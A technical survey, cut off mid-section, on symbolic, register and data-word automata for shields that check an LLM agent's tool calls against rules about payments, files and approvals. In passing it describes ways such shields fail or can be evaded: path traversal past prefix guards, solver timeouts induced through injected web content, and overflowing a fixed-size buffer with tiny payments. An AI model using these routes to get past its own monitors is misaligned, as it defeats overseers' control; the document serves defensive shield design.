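# Symbolic, register and data-word automata for shielding agents whose tool calls carry unbounded arguments

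## Tool calls with unbounded arguments and what a shield decides

A language-model agent acts on the outside world through tool calls. The program around the model offers it a short, fixed list of tools, such as a payment service or a document store, and the model calls a tool by naming it and filling in its arguments. In pay(17, 800), the tool is pay, and the arguments are a payee's number and an amount. Although the tools are known in advance, there is no limit on the values their arguments can take. An amount can be any integer, a file path or a message can be any string, and an identifier may not exist yet when someone writes the rules.

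A shield is a component between an agent and its tools that checks each proposed call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to programs that learn by trial and error. In both, an algorithm computes the shield from the rules, with a proof that the rules will hold, but it assumes a finite set of possible actions. Tool calls with unbounded arguments violate this assumption, and several families of automata and logics avoid it, with very different trade-offs.

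### Traces and data words

The trace of a session is the sequence of its tool calls. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define an agent's trace this way and note that the set of possible entries may be infinite, because a call's fields range over unbounded values. They also store each tool's result in the entry for the call that produced it. The result is available only once the tool returns, so a rule about what a lookup returned can restrict later calls but cannot stop the lookup itself.

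In automata theory such a sequence is called a data word, and each of its letters consists of a label from a finite set and one or more values from an infinite set. *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions* (Piórkowski, 2026) gives the example of the labels a, b, a, a, b with the values 10, 42, 5, 97, 42. An automaton or formula can inspect the values only through a few fixed relations, such as equality alone or equality and order. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) uses equality alone, and in its setting consistently renaming all the values never changes whether a word belongs to a language. This suits payee numbers, which are only names, but not amounts, since renaming 800 as 1,200 can turn a permitted payment into a forbidden one.

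### Six rules and one trace

The following rules recur throughout, because each asks for something that the others do not.

- P1: a payment is at most 1,000.
- P2: pay(x) may occur only after approve(x), for every payee x.
- P3: the payee is the one that the latest lookup returned.
- P4: export(d, a) may occur only if an owner of document d consented to address a within the preceding 24 hours.
- P5: payments, plus a fee of 0 to 20 that the bank adds after each of them, never exceed 2,000 in total.
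- P6: the agent unlocks a locked record r before the session ends, and unlocking needs a token for r that the environment may refuse.

The environment is everything the agent does not control, which here means the bank, the tools' answers and the service that issues tokens. A trace of six calls illustrates P1 to P3.

| Step | Call | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup returns 17 | holds | holds | holds |
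| 2 | approve(17) | holds | holds | holds |
| 3 | approve(42) | holds | holds | holds |
| 4 | pay(17, 800) | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | pay(42, 1200) | broken | holds | broken |
| 6 | pay(99, 50) | holds | broken | broken |

The fifth call violates P1 because it exceeds the limit, and P3 because it goes to payee 42 when the latest lookup returned 17. It satisfies P2 because payee 42 has an approval. The sixth call is small enough to satisfy P1, but it violates P2 and P3 because payee 99 has no approval and did not come from the lookup. A checker can decide P1 from the call alone. For P3, it must remember one number and overwrite it at every lookup. For P2, it must remember which payees have approval, and that set can grow for as long as the session lasts. P4 involves a clock and a relation between people and documents, P5 involves a running total that the bank contributes to, and P6 imposes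 a duty that the agent can fail by doing nothing.

### The classical shield as a game

Classical shields use rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines true-or-false statements using "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Alshiekh and colleagues use it for a hot-water tank whose valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. With G for "always" and X for "next", half of that rule is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. This is a safety rule, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and no later step can repair it.

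An algorithm translates such a rule into a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and letter. Some states count as unsafe, and *Shielded Analysis* (2026) assumes, without loss of generality, that a run that enters an unsafe state never returns to a safe one. A second automaton describes what the environment can do, which in the example is how fast the tank fills and drains. Together the two automata form a game on a finite graph. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines this game by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a set T(s, a) of possible next states. The controller picks the action, the environment picks the next state from T(s, a), and the controller loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state.

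The algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with D₀, the set of unsafe states, and in each round adds the states in which the environment has a damaging answer to every action:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, T(s, a) contains a state in Dᵢ }

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one such round with a delivery drone in a southwest wind. In a cell close to a building, the drone can move north or east, and the wind can carry it into the building either way. The cell therefore joins the dangerous set in the first round, even though a drone there has not hit anything. The process eventually stops because the sets only grow and the graph is finite, and it takes time linear in the size of the graph.

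The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the controller can follow the rules whatever the environment does. The shield permits action a in state s exactly when every state in T(s, a) lies in W. Cano and colleagues call the resulting strategy maximally permissive because it disables an action only where allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Realizability is the question of whether a winning strategy exists from the initial state, and synthesis is the task of constructing one.

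For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtain a game with 602 states. The tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second. The shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres and fill the tank from 94. The figure 93 follows from the game rather than from an explicit rule, and it is correct only if the description of the environment is correct. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model. If the bank in P5 one day charges a fee of 25, a shield designed for fees of at most 20 guarantees nothing about the total.

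### Where integers and strings break the construction

The tank example already has an infinite domain, because the water level is a real number. Alshiekh and colleagues made it finite by hand, with a rule automaton that reads only three labels for the level: below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99. This kind of grouping is called a finite quotient. It sorts infinitely many values into finitely many classes, and the shield treats all the values in a class alike. P1 has an obvious finite quotient, with amounts up to 1,000 in one class and larger amounts in the other. Quotients are not always so easy to find. Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues, writing about programs that infer models of software, remark that manual abstractions require insight into how a system's control and data depend on each other. P2 and P3 have no exact finite quotient, as the discussion of register automata will show.

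Without a quotient, the construction fails at several points. The automaton's transition table needs an entry for every letter. Piórkowski gives the example of the set of all one-letter words, a simple language that still requires infinitely many transitions over an infinite alphabet. Software stores amounts in a fixed number of bits, which makes their range finite, but a table with 2⁶⁴ rows is still too large to use.

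An automaton for P3 also needs infinitely many states, because it must distinguish "the latest lookup returned 17" from "the latest lookup returned 18", and likewise for every other possible value. Useful models restrict the infinite part of the state space, for instance to a fixed number of registers that store values from the trace. Without any restriction, automata with infinite state spaces can recognise every language, as *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (2024) points out, and no algorithm can analyse a class that contains every language.

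The backward computation may also run forever. Suppose the bank deducts 1 after every call, no call adds money, and the balance must never fall below zero. The first round marks a balance of 0 as lost, the second marks a balance of 1, and so on. Every balance is lost, but each round marks only one more, so the computation never finishes.

The usual solution is to use formulas that describe whole sets of values. A theory is a logical language for one data domain, such as integer arithmetic or strings, in which each symbol has a fixed meaning. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that tries to find values that make a formula of the theory true, or to prove that none exist. For example, if the total so far is 1,500, a solver can find that an amount of 600 is within a limit of 1,000 and still takes the total past 2,000, without trying every amount in turn. *Shield Synthesis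 for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to build shields. In LTL modulo theories, a formula such as "amount is at most 1,000" can appear wherever ordinary LTL has a true-or-false statement.

A method that accepts such rules may still depend on a finite quotient. Rodríguez and colleagues translate the rule into an ordinary LTL formula. To do this, their algorithm automatically groups the environment's infinitely many moves into finitely many classes according to the choices each move leaves the system. Xiao and colleagues fix a set of tests in advance, and since each test is either true or false at a given call, their automata also read a finite alphabet. Automating the grouping saves labour and removes a source of human error, but it works only for rules that have a suitable quotient.

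None of these methods can check, on its own, a rule about what a message means. Suppose that the agent can send messages and that a further rule requires that no message reveal a salary. A theory of strings can express that a message contains the word "salary" or a currency sign followed by digits, but not that it reveals a salary, since "she earns exactly twice what you do" may do that without a single digit. Every method treated here needs an external test for this, which could be a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and takes the answer as true or false. The proof then covers what the shield does with the answer but does not establish that the answer is right. Könighofer and colleagues likewise note that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

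### Judging, monitoring, blocking and looking ahead

When people say that a shield "enforces" a rule, they may mean any of four tasks, and unbounded arguments make each task harder by a different amount.

A shield's least demanding task is to judge one call by itself. Bloem and colleagues illustrate it with traffic lights at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A truth table is enough to check both rules at any moment. P1 is the same kind of rule because it does not depend on anything earlier in the session.

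A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it grows and reports when a rule is broken. This requires memory. At the same crossing, for example, the lights may not switch from green on one road to green on the other without passing through red on both. A truth table cannot express this rule, so Bloem and colleagues use an automaton with three states besides the error state. For P2, P3 and P4, the memory must also hold argument values. A monitor's verdict may also be provisional. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts because the trace so far can satisfy or violate a rule either permanently or temporarily. Under P6, a locked record is a temporary violation. Unlocking the record later repairs the violation, and ending the session with the record still locked makes it permanent.

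To block a violating call, the monitor has to run before the tool does and work out the verdict the call would produce. The system of Xiao and colleagues refuses a call when the violation would be permanent. The shield of Bloem and colleagues works on a circuit, which must produce an output at every step, so it substitutes a correct output that deviates from the original as little as possible. A tool call can usually fail without harm, which makes refusal the natural choice for agents. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish post-shielding, where the shield checks the action the agent has chosen, from pre-shielding, where it gives the agent a list of all safe actions beforehand. Pre-shielding becomes awkward with unbounded arguments, because the list may be infinite and only a formula can then represent it.

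The classical game exists to let a shield look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, where the controller has to brake long before the edge, while nothing has yet gone wrong. P1 to P4 do not need lookahead, because an agent can break them only by making a call, and the shield can always refuse that call when the agent proposes it. P5 does need it, because the bank can add a fee after a payment, before the agent can act again. If the total stands at 1,000 and the agent proposes to pay 990, the new total of 1,990 is within the limit, but a fee of 20 would push it over. The shield therefore has to allow for the largest possible fee before it lets the payment through.

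P6 requires a different kind of foresight, because once the agent has locked r and the environment refuses the token, no later call can satisfy the rule. The shield therefore has to refuse the lock unless the agent already holds the token. This keeps unlocking possible but does not guarantee it. Könighofer and colleagues note that keeping an agent out of states where a goal has become impossible guarantees the goal only under further assumptions about the agent's behaviour. A shield for P6 must either rely on such an assumption or issue the unlock call itself.

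What each job costs depends on the class of rules, and a handful of standard terms state the cost. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. If it is undecidable, no computer of any speed helps, and one has to narrow the class of rules or accept a procedure that sometimes fails to answer. For decidable questions, with n for the length of the input and p for some polynomial, three classes matter:

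- PSPACE: an algorithm needs at most p(n) units of memory, though possibly exponential time.
- EXPTIME: an algorithm needs at most 2 to the power p(n) steps.
- 2EXPTIME: an algorithm needs at most 2 to the power 2 to the power p(n) steps.

With n = 10 and p(n) = n, the EXPTIME bound is 1,024 steps and the 2EXPTIME bound is a number of more than 300 digits. These are worst-case bounds, and many practical rule sets stay far below them. The input is usually the text of the rules. Computing a shield may take many steps, but it happens once, before the agent starts, whereas monitoring happens at every call and, for a rule like P2, can require more computation as the session goes on.

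## Rules about a single call: symbolic automata

P1 needs no memory, and many other rules need very little. Suppose an agent has to follow this path rule: after opening a file under /hr/ but outside /hr/public/, it may not open any file whose name ends in .key. The rule is meant to stop an agent that has opened personnel records from collecting credentials in the same session. A checker only has to remember whether the agent has already opened such a record, since it can read everything else from the current call. A few states are therefore enough, even though the alphabet of possible calls is infinite. Symbolic finite automata fit this case because their transitions are labelled with predicates (true-or-false conditions on a letter) instead of single letters.

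### Predicates in place of letters

An algorithm for such automata has to work with the predicates alone. It must be able to combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and to find out whether any letter satisfies the result. D'Antoni and Veanes (2017), in *The power of symbolic automata and transducers*, use the term effective Boolean algebra for a structure that allows this. It has four parts:

- a set D of letters, which may be infinite (here, all possible tool calls with their arguments);
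- a set Ψ of predicates, which contains φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ and ¬φ whenever it contains φ and ψ;
- a function that gives, for each predicate φ, the set ⟦φ⟧ of letters that satisfy it;
- two special predicates, ⊤, which every letter satisfies, and ⊥, which none does.

"Effective" means that an algorithm can carry out these operations and can always decide whether ⟦φ⟧ is empty. In software, the algebra is an interface with a few functions, often implemented with an SMT solver. The automata algorithms access the alphabet only through these functions, so an engineer can change the predicate language without rewriting the algorithms.

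A symbolic finite automaton consists of such an algebra, a finite set of states with one initial state and some final states, and a finite set of transitions (p, φ, q). It can move from p to q on any letter that satisfies the guard φ, and it accepts a word if some sequence of moves reads the whole word and ends in a final state. It is deterministic if no letter satisfies the guards of two transitions from the same state to different states.

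Four predicates are enough for P1 and the path rule:

- a: the call is a payment of more than 1,000.
- b: the call opens a file under /hr/.
- c: the call opens a file under /hr/public/.
- d: the call opens a file whose name ends in .key.

The automaton for P1 has one state and a loop with the guard ¬a. The automaton for the path rule has two states, "clear" and "restricted", both final. A call that satisfies b ∧ ¬c moves it from clear to restricted, and any other call leaves it in clear. The only transition from restricted is a loop with the guard ¬d, so if a later call opens a key file, the automaton has no transition to take and rejects the trace. If the agent opens /hr/public/rota.txt, then /hr/pay/june.csv, then /etc/tls/server.key, the second call moves the automaton to restricted and the third breaks the rule.

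Because the whole call is one letter, a guard can also compare two arguments of the same call, for example to require that a transfer's source and destination differ. A guard on a path tests only the path's text. The string /hr/public/../pay/june.csv begins with /hr/public/ but refers to a personnel record, so the shield has to resolve a path before testing it.

To monitor a session, a program substitutes each call's values into the guards and follows the transition whose guard is true. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses symbolic automata in this way to check whether simulated drives match a described traffic scenario. Evaluating ordinary guards doesn't require a search for satisfying values. The solver is used mostly beforehand, when someone combines or compares rules.

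### Where the algorithms call the solver

**Intersection** produces one automaton that enforces two rules together. Each state is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and each transition combines a pair of transitions under the conjunction of their guards. The algorithm checks every conjunction with the solver and drops those that no letter satisfies. If each automaton has m transitions, this takes about m² solver calls. Combining P1 with the path rule gives two states again, with ¬a added to every guard. The guard from clear to restricted becomes b ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬a, which simplifies to b ∧ ¬c because no call both pays and opens a file.

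**Complement** turns an automaton for the traces that keep a rule into one for the traces that break it. The automaton must first be deterministic and have a move for every letter. To supply any missing moves, the algorithm adds a non-final sink state and, from each state, a transition to the sink for any letter that satisfies none of the guards leaving that state. The solver checks whether such a letter exists. In the path rule, the restricted state gains a transition to the sink with the guard d, while the clear state needs none. The algorithm then swaps the final and non-final states.

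**Determinisation** is necessary when an automaton can make more than one move on the same letter. For instance, an automaton that looks for a payment exactly two calls after a key file is opened can guess which opening will matter. The deterministic version tracks the set of states the original could be in, and its guards combine the original guards. According to D'Antoni and Veanes, n states and k different predicates can grow to 2ⁿ states and 2ᵏ predicates. Determinising an ordinary automaton risks only the growth in states.

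An **emptiness** check determines whether an automaton accepts any trace. The solver checks each guard once, the algorithm removes transitions whose guards are unsatisfiable, and a graph search looks for a path to a final state. If one exists, the solver can supply a call for each step, which gives a concrete trace.

Two automata are **equivalent** if they accept the same traces. To check this, the algorithm uses intersection and complement to build an automaton that accepts the traces on which the two differ, then tests it for emptiness. This is useful after someone rewrites a policy, because any trace it finds is a session that only one of the two versions accepts.

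**Minimisation** merges states that accept the same continuations of the trace. In *Minimization of Symbolic Automata*, D'Antoni and Veanes (2014) adapt two classical algorithms for this. The first starts by marking every pair of one final and one non-final state as distinct. It then marks any other pair whose states have transitions into a marked pair, provided the solver finds a letter that satisfies both guards. The second is Hopcroft's algorithm, which in its classical form loops over the letters of the alphabet and therefore needs a finite alphabet.

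### Minterms: the finite quotient returns

An algorithm can list all 2ⁿ ways to make each of n predicates true or false. The combinations that at least one letter satisfies are called minterms. Every letter satisfies exactly one minterm, so the minterms divide an infinite alphabet into finitely many classes, which can serve as a finite alphabet.

The predicates a, b, c and d have 16 combinations of truth values. If a is true, the other three must be false because a payment opens no file, so only one of those eight combinations is possible. If a is false, two of the eight are impossible because a file under /hr/public/ is always under /hr/, which leaves six and brings the total to seven minterms.

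| True predicates | Example call | From "clear" | From "restricted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | pay(42, 1200) | broken | broken |
| none | pay(17, 800) | clear | restricted |
| d | open(/etc/tls/server.key) | clear | broken |
| b | open(/hr/pay/june.csv) | restricted | restricted |
| b, d | open(/hr/pay/sign.key) | restricted | broken |
| b, c | open(/hr/public/rota.txt) | clear | restricted |
| b, c, d | open(/hr/public/site.key) | clear | broken |

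The table is an ordinary finite automaton over seven letters. Replacing pay(17, 800) with pay(99, 3) anywhere in a trace cannot change the verdict, since both calls satisfy the same minterm. The minterms therefore form a finite quotient, which is exact for the two rules. The automaton still relies on a finite set of classes, but an algorithm computes them from the rules, so nobody has to choose them by hand. No symbolic finite automaton can express a rule without an exact finite quotient, such as P2 or P3, however rich its predicates are. The predicate valuations that Xiao and colleagues use as the alphabet for their automata are also minterms, provided that some call can produce them.

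The classes depend on the predicates the algorithm starts from. In each of two pairs of rows in the table, both rows lead to the same result, and an algorithm that starts from the complete guards of the combined automaton instead of a, b, c and d finds only five minterms. Tamm and Veanes (2018), in *Theoretical Aspects of Symbolic Automata*, define canonical minterms, which depend on the accepted language and not on how it is written down.

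The number of minterms can be exponential in the number of transitions, according to *Simulation Algorithms for Symbolic Automata (Technical Report)* (2018). In the minimisation paper, D'Antoni and Veanes reach this worst case with k predicates on a binary number, where the i-th predicate is true if the i-th bit is 1. Each number below 2ᵏ then has its own minterm. With k = 11, Hopcroft's algorithm over minterms took a second, while methods without minterms took less than a millisecond.

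Their measurements on practical regular expressions look much better. Each of 1,850 automata built from expressions on a public website had fewer minterms than predicates, and a typical expression for map coordinates had 16 predicates and 7 minterms. In randomly generated automata over pairs of a string and an integer, which resemble tool calls more closely, the number of minterms grew quickly and both adapted classical algorithms became impractical. A third algorithm, which D'Antoni and Veanes designed to avoid computing all minterms in advance, still minimised automata of up to 96 states in under 1.5 seconds. It splits a group of states only when the solver confirms that some letter separates them.

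A policy writer can estimate the number of classes from the tools and arguments that the rules test. Class counts for different tools add, as in the table, where one class of payments is added to six others. Counts for independent arguments of the same tool multiply, so five classes each for the amount, recipient and memo of a transfer give 125. Thresholds on a single number add few classes, since k of them divide the number line into only k + 1 intervals.

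### Working without a list of minterms

Veanes, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Automata*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, avoid the list by storing each state's moves as nested tests. One of their examples is an LTL formula which requires a number x to be positive at every step, and even until a step at which it is divisible by 3. After reading a value of x, the algorithm works out what the rest of the trace must satisfy:

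1. If x is not positive, the formula is false for good.
2. Otherwise, if 3 divides x, only "always positive" remains.
3. Otherwise, if x is even, the whole formula remains.
4. Otherwise, the formula is false for good.

The first two tests do not decide the outcome for the value 8, and evaluation stops at the third, so nothing changes. The solver removes branches that no value can reach, such as a branch of an inner test that an outer test has already ruled out. The algorithm negates the formula by negating only the outcomes and leaving the tests unchanged, which gives a complement without determinisation. *Derivative-Guided Symbolic Execution* (2024) also uses this technique, known as symbolic derivatives, to avoid building all the classes at the start.

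Veanes and colleagues use nested tests mainly to extend symbolic automata to infinite traces. An infinite trace has no last state, so a Büchi automaton accepts it if some run passes through a final state infinitely often. This matters for an agent that serves requests indefinitely under a rule such as "every request eventually receives an answer". Their logic is a form of LTL modulo theories in which each predicate concerns one letter, so minterms would still give a finite quotient, but the algorithm doesn't have to list the minterms.

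### Choosing a predicate language

A richer predicate language lets people write rules more directly but makes satisfiability harder, and some languages leave it undecidable.

| Language | Example | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | amount is at least 1,001 | decidable |
| Linear integer arithmetic | amount + tip ≤ 1,000 | decidable |
| Integer arithmetic with products of variables | quantity × price ≤ 1,000 | undecidable |
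| Regular expressions | path ends in .key | decidable |
| Equations between strings | address = user + "@" + domain | decidable |
| String equations with lengths and text-to-number conversion | the number in the memo equals the memo's length | undecidable |

Intervals are naturally suited to plain limits on amounts. *On the Complexity of Symbolic Finite-State Automata* (2020) defines an interval algebra whose basic predicates have the form [a, b), meaning the integers from a up to but not including b, where b may be infinity. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) uses the same kind of predicate on natural numbers. In this notation, P1 forbids payments in [1001, ∞). Linear arithmetic adds sums, multiplication by constants and comparisons between arguments.

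Regular expressions can express most rules about paths and addresses, such as required prefixes, required suffixes and forbidden substrings. Each expression checks a single argument, while the states of the symbolic automaton connect one call with the next. Many programming languages also offer backreferences, which require a later piece of text to repeat an earlier one. Expressions with backreferences can describe languages that are not regular, and it is undecidable whether two such expressions match a common string.

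Undecidability is a property of a whole language of formulas, so a solver can still settle many individual formulas with products. A monitor can always multiply a given quantity by a given price. The difficulty arises when an algorithm must determine whether some quantity and price satisfy a guard. Limiting integers to 64 bits makes this question decidable, although the search may still take too long.

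### When the solver gives no answer

An SMT solver can return "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown", or run out of time. Before a session starts, it is safe to treat a guard with an unknown result as satisfiable and keep its transition. If no call satisfies the guard, the monitor will never use that transition. An emptiness or equivalence check may then report a trace that cannot happen, but its "empty" and "equivalent" answers remain correct. However, when computing a shield with lookahead, keeping an impossible environment move only makes the shield more cautious, while keeping an impossible agent move could lead the shield to rely on a call that does not exist.

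Some shields still need the solver during a session. One that replaces a forbidden call must search for permitted arguments, and one that looks ahead under P5 must check whether any possible fee breaks the limit. Xiao and colleagues describe another system, Agent-C, which solves an SMT query over the trace at every call. A shield that uses the solver during a session should allow a call only when the solver has proved that no violation is possible, and should refuse it after "unknown" or a timeout.

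This policy will sometimes refuse harmless calls, but permitting calls on a timeout would be worse. An attacker who can influence an argument, perhaps through a web page that the agent reads, might craft text that makes the solver time out. Refusing the call lets the attacker obstruct the agent, but permitting it would let the attacker get past the rules. Guards that need no solver can stall too. Many regular-expression libraries search by trial and error and take exponential time on certain texts, a problem that automaton-based matchers avoid.

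Refusing a call is not always safe either. Under P6, refusing an unlock call can leave a record locked until the session ends. For duties like this, the shield needs a fallback call that someone has checked in advance. A limit on the solver's steps is also better than a limit in seconds, because under a time limit the same call could pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

### Guards that relate neighbouring calls

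A guard in a symbolic automaton tests one letter, so it cannot express a rule that the agent must not pay the same payee twice in a row. Extended symbolic automata remove this limit by letting one transition read several consecutive letters. For example, a transition with the guard x₁ = x₂ reads two calls and compares their payees. This adds expressive power only when the alphabet is infinite, since with a finite alphabet the states can record the previous letter.

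The extension makes automata much harder to analyze. D'Antoni and Veanes (2013), in *Equivalence of Extended Symbolic Finite Transducers*, prove that emptiness remains decidable but equivalence does not, even when the solver can decide every individual guard. They also prove that it is undecidable whether an extended automaton accepts every trace, or whether two of them accept any trace in common.

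A window of two letters is enough to cause this. Suppose each letter describes the complete state of a simple computer with two unbounded counters. One automaton reads letters 1 and 2 together, then 3 and 4, and so on, checking that the second letter of each pair follows from the first by a legal step. Another reads letter 1 alone, then checks letters 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. A trace that both accept is a complete legal run of the computer, so deciding whether such a trace exists would mean deciding whether the computer halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

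Extended automata are also not closed under intersection or complement. For the rule about repeated payees, an automaton can recognise violations by reading calls one at a time and guessing where the offending pair begins. But no general construction turns it into an automaton for the traces that keep the rule, which is the usual way to derive permitted behaviour from violations.

Decidability returns if every guard is Cartesian, meaning that it is equivalent to a conjunction of conditions on one letter each. "Both payments exceed 500" is Cartesian, but "both payments go to the same payee" is not, because it compares the two payments. In D'Antoni and Veanes's test, a solver finds one pair that satisfies the guard, fixes each position in turn to get a condition on the other, and checks whether the two conditions together are equivalent to the guard. For the guard x₁ = x₂ and the pair (17,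 17), the conditions allow only 17 in each position, but (18, 18) also satisfies the guard, so the guard is not Cartesian.

Cartesian extended automata recognise exactly the same languages as symbolic finite automata, so the restriction restores the algorithms but removes the added expressive power. Some guards that relate two letters can still be rewritten to satisfy it. If amounts are non-negative integers, "two consecutive payments total at most 1,000" becomes 1,001 Cartesian cases: the first payment is 0 and the second at most 1,000, the first is 1 and the second at most 999, and so on. The guard x₁ = x₂ over an unbounded set of payees cannot be rewritten as a finite list of such cases.

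Even without the restriction, a longer window would not capture P3, because any number of other calls can come between a lookup and the payment that depends on it. Register automata can store the payee's number until the payment, and symbolic register automata combine such storage with predicates.

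## Rules that compare a call with earlier values: register automata

P2 allows payments only to approved payees, and P3 only to the payee that the latest lookup returned. Neither rule has an exact finite quotient. To see why, suppose that someone has sorted all possible calls into finitely many classes and that the shield reads only the class of each call. There are infinitely many payees, so for some two of them, u and v, the calls pay(u, 50) and pay(v, 50) fall into the same class. These two traces then give the shield exactly the same input:

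- approve(u), pay(u, 50)
- approve(u), pay(v, 50)

P2 permits the payment to u and forbids the payment to v, so either verdict is wrong for one of the traces. The same argument applies to P3 if a lookup that returns u replaces approve(u). Adding classes does not help, since any finite number of them leaves such a pair, and neither does adding memory, because the shield receives the same input for both traces.

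If payee numbers have a fixed length, an exact quotient exists, with one class for each number, but the resulting automata are too large to use in practice. With eight-digit numbers, an ordinary automaton needs about 100 million states for P3 and 2 to the power of 100 million states for P2, one for each possible set of approved payees.

A coarse grouping can still be safe if the shield blocks more than the rule requires. Suppose a company gives each of its twenty regular suppliers its own class and puts everyone else in a class called "other". A shield that allows payments to regular suppliers after their approval and refuses every payment to "other" never allows a violation of P2. But it also refuses legitimate payments, such as pay(99, 50) after approve(99) when supplier 99 is in "other". If the shield instead treated one approval in "other" as an approval of the whole class, it would refuse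 no legitimate payment but would let unapproved ones through.

### States and registers

A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers, each empty or holding one value. Kaminski and Francez introduced the model in *Finite-Memory Automata* (1990) and published the full paper in 1994. According to *Regular Expressions for Languages over Infinite Alphabets* (Kaminski and Tan, 2006), the model extended an earlier one whose registers held variable names, and was meant to give infinite alphabets a counterpart of the regular languages.

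Exibard, Filiot and Reynier (2019), in *Synthesis of Data Word Transducers*, define a transition by five parts:

- the state in which it starts;
- a label, such as pay;
- a test, which combines conditions of the form "equal to register r" and "different from register r" using "and", "or" and "not";
- a set of registers, possibly empty, into which the automaton copies the current value;
- the state in which it ends.

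A configuration consists of a state and the contents of all registers. There are infinitely many configurations, although the automaton has a finite description. The automaton can only compare a value with stored values or copy it, so it cannot add two amounts or test whether one exceeds 1,000.

P3 needs a single register r, which is empty at the start, and two states, "ok" and "broken". The value that matters in a payment is the payee, and in a lookup it is the payee that the tool returned. From "ok", the automaton moves as follows:

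1. On a lookup, it copies the returned payee into r and stays in "ok".
2. On a payment to the payee in r, it stays in "ok".
3. On a payment to anyone else, or on any payment while r is empty, it moves to "broken".
4. On any other call, it stays in "ok" and leaves r alone.

A shield that refuses a call keeps the configuration it had before that call. On the example trace it therefore behaves like this:

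| Step | Call | r before the call | Payee compared with r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup returns 17 | empty | no comparison | r becomes 17 |
| 2 | approve(17) | 17 | no comparison | allowed |
| 3 | approve(42) | 17 | no comparison | allowed |
| 4 | pay(17, 800) | 17 | equal | allowed |
| 5 | pay(42, 1200) | 17 | different | refused |
| 6 | pay(99, 50) | 17 | different | refused |

The shield has to update r when the lookup returns, not when the agent proposes it. If the agent runs two lookups at once, the "latest" one could be the last to start or the last to finish, so whoever writes the rule has to choose.

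### Why P2 outgrows any fixed number of registers

A register automaton is deterministic if no value can satisfy the tests of two transitions with the same starting state and label. The trace then determines the configuration, as it does for P3.

No deterministic register automaton can handle P2. If an automaton has two registers and the trace begins with approve(17), approve(42), approve(63), at least one of the three payees is in neither register. Suppose it is 17, and the next call is either pay(17, 50) or pay(99, 50), where 99 has not occurred before. Both payees differ from every stored value, so every test gives the same result for both and the automaton takes the same transition. It must therefore accept both payments or reject both, but P2 permits only the payment to 17. The same argument applies to k registers after k + 1 approvals of different payees. *Towards Efficient Matching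 of Regexes with Backreferences using Register Set Automata* (Havlena, Holík and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar argument to show that no deterministic register automaton can detect whether some value occurs twice.

*Hyper-Minimization for Deterministic Register Automata* (Li, Tang and Yen, 2026) uses the notion of a memorable value, which makes this limit easy to check. An earlier value is memorable if replacing it with a new value throughout some continuation of the trace changes the verdict. A deterministic automaton has to keep every memorable value in a register. Only the result of the latest lookup is memorable under P3, but every approved payee is memorable under P2, because pay(17, 50) becomes a violation when 99 replaces 17. Before choosing an automaton, a policy writer can therefore ask how many earlier values may still affect a verdict and whether that number has an upper limit.

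In practice, a shield has too few registers whenever it keeps earlier values in a buffer of fixed size, such as the last 100 approvals. Under P2, a shield that allows payments only to payees in its buffer will wrongly block a payment to someone whose approval has dropped out. Under other rules, a shield can wrongly allow a payment. Suppose no payee may receive two payments in one session, and the shield keeps the last 100 payees paid. A payee who has dropped out of the buffer looks new, so the shield allows a second payment. An attacker who can influence the agent might cause this deliberately by having it make 100 tiny payments in between. Under such a rule, the safe response to a full buffer is to refuse payments to any payee who is not in it.

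One can also change the rule to fit a fixed number of registers. If at most three approvals can be valid at a time and a fourth cancels the oldest, three registers are enough for an exact shield.

Havlena and colleagues remove the limit by letting each register hold a set of values. Their register set automata can add the current value to a set, merge or clear sets, and test whether a set contains the current value. One such register handles P2 deterministically, since each approval adds a payee to the set and each payment tests whether the payee is in it. For a fixed deterministic register set automaton, checking a trace over an infinite alphabet takes time at most quadratic in the trace's length. Deciding in advance whether the automaton accepts any trace is possible but takes far longer. In the worst case, the time grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows every tower of exponentials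 of fixed height.

### Guessing a value, and checking every value

Some register automata have several possible transitions for the same call, so one trace can have many runs. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a trace if at least one run ends in an accepting state, while a universal automaton accepts only if every run does, and a run that gets stuck counts as a failure.

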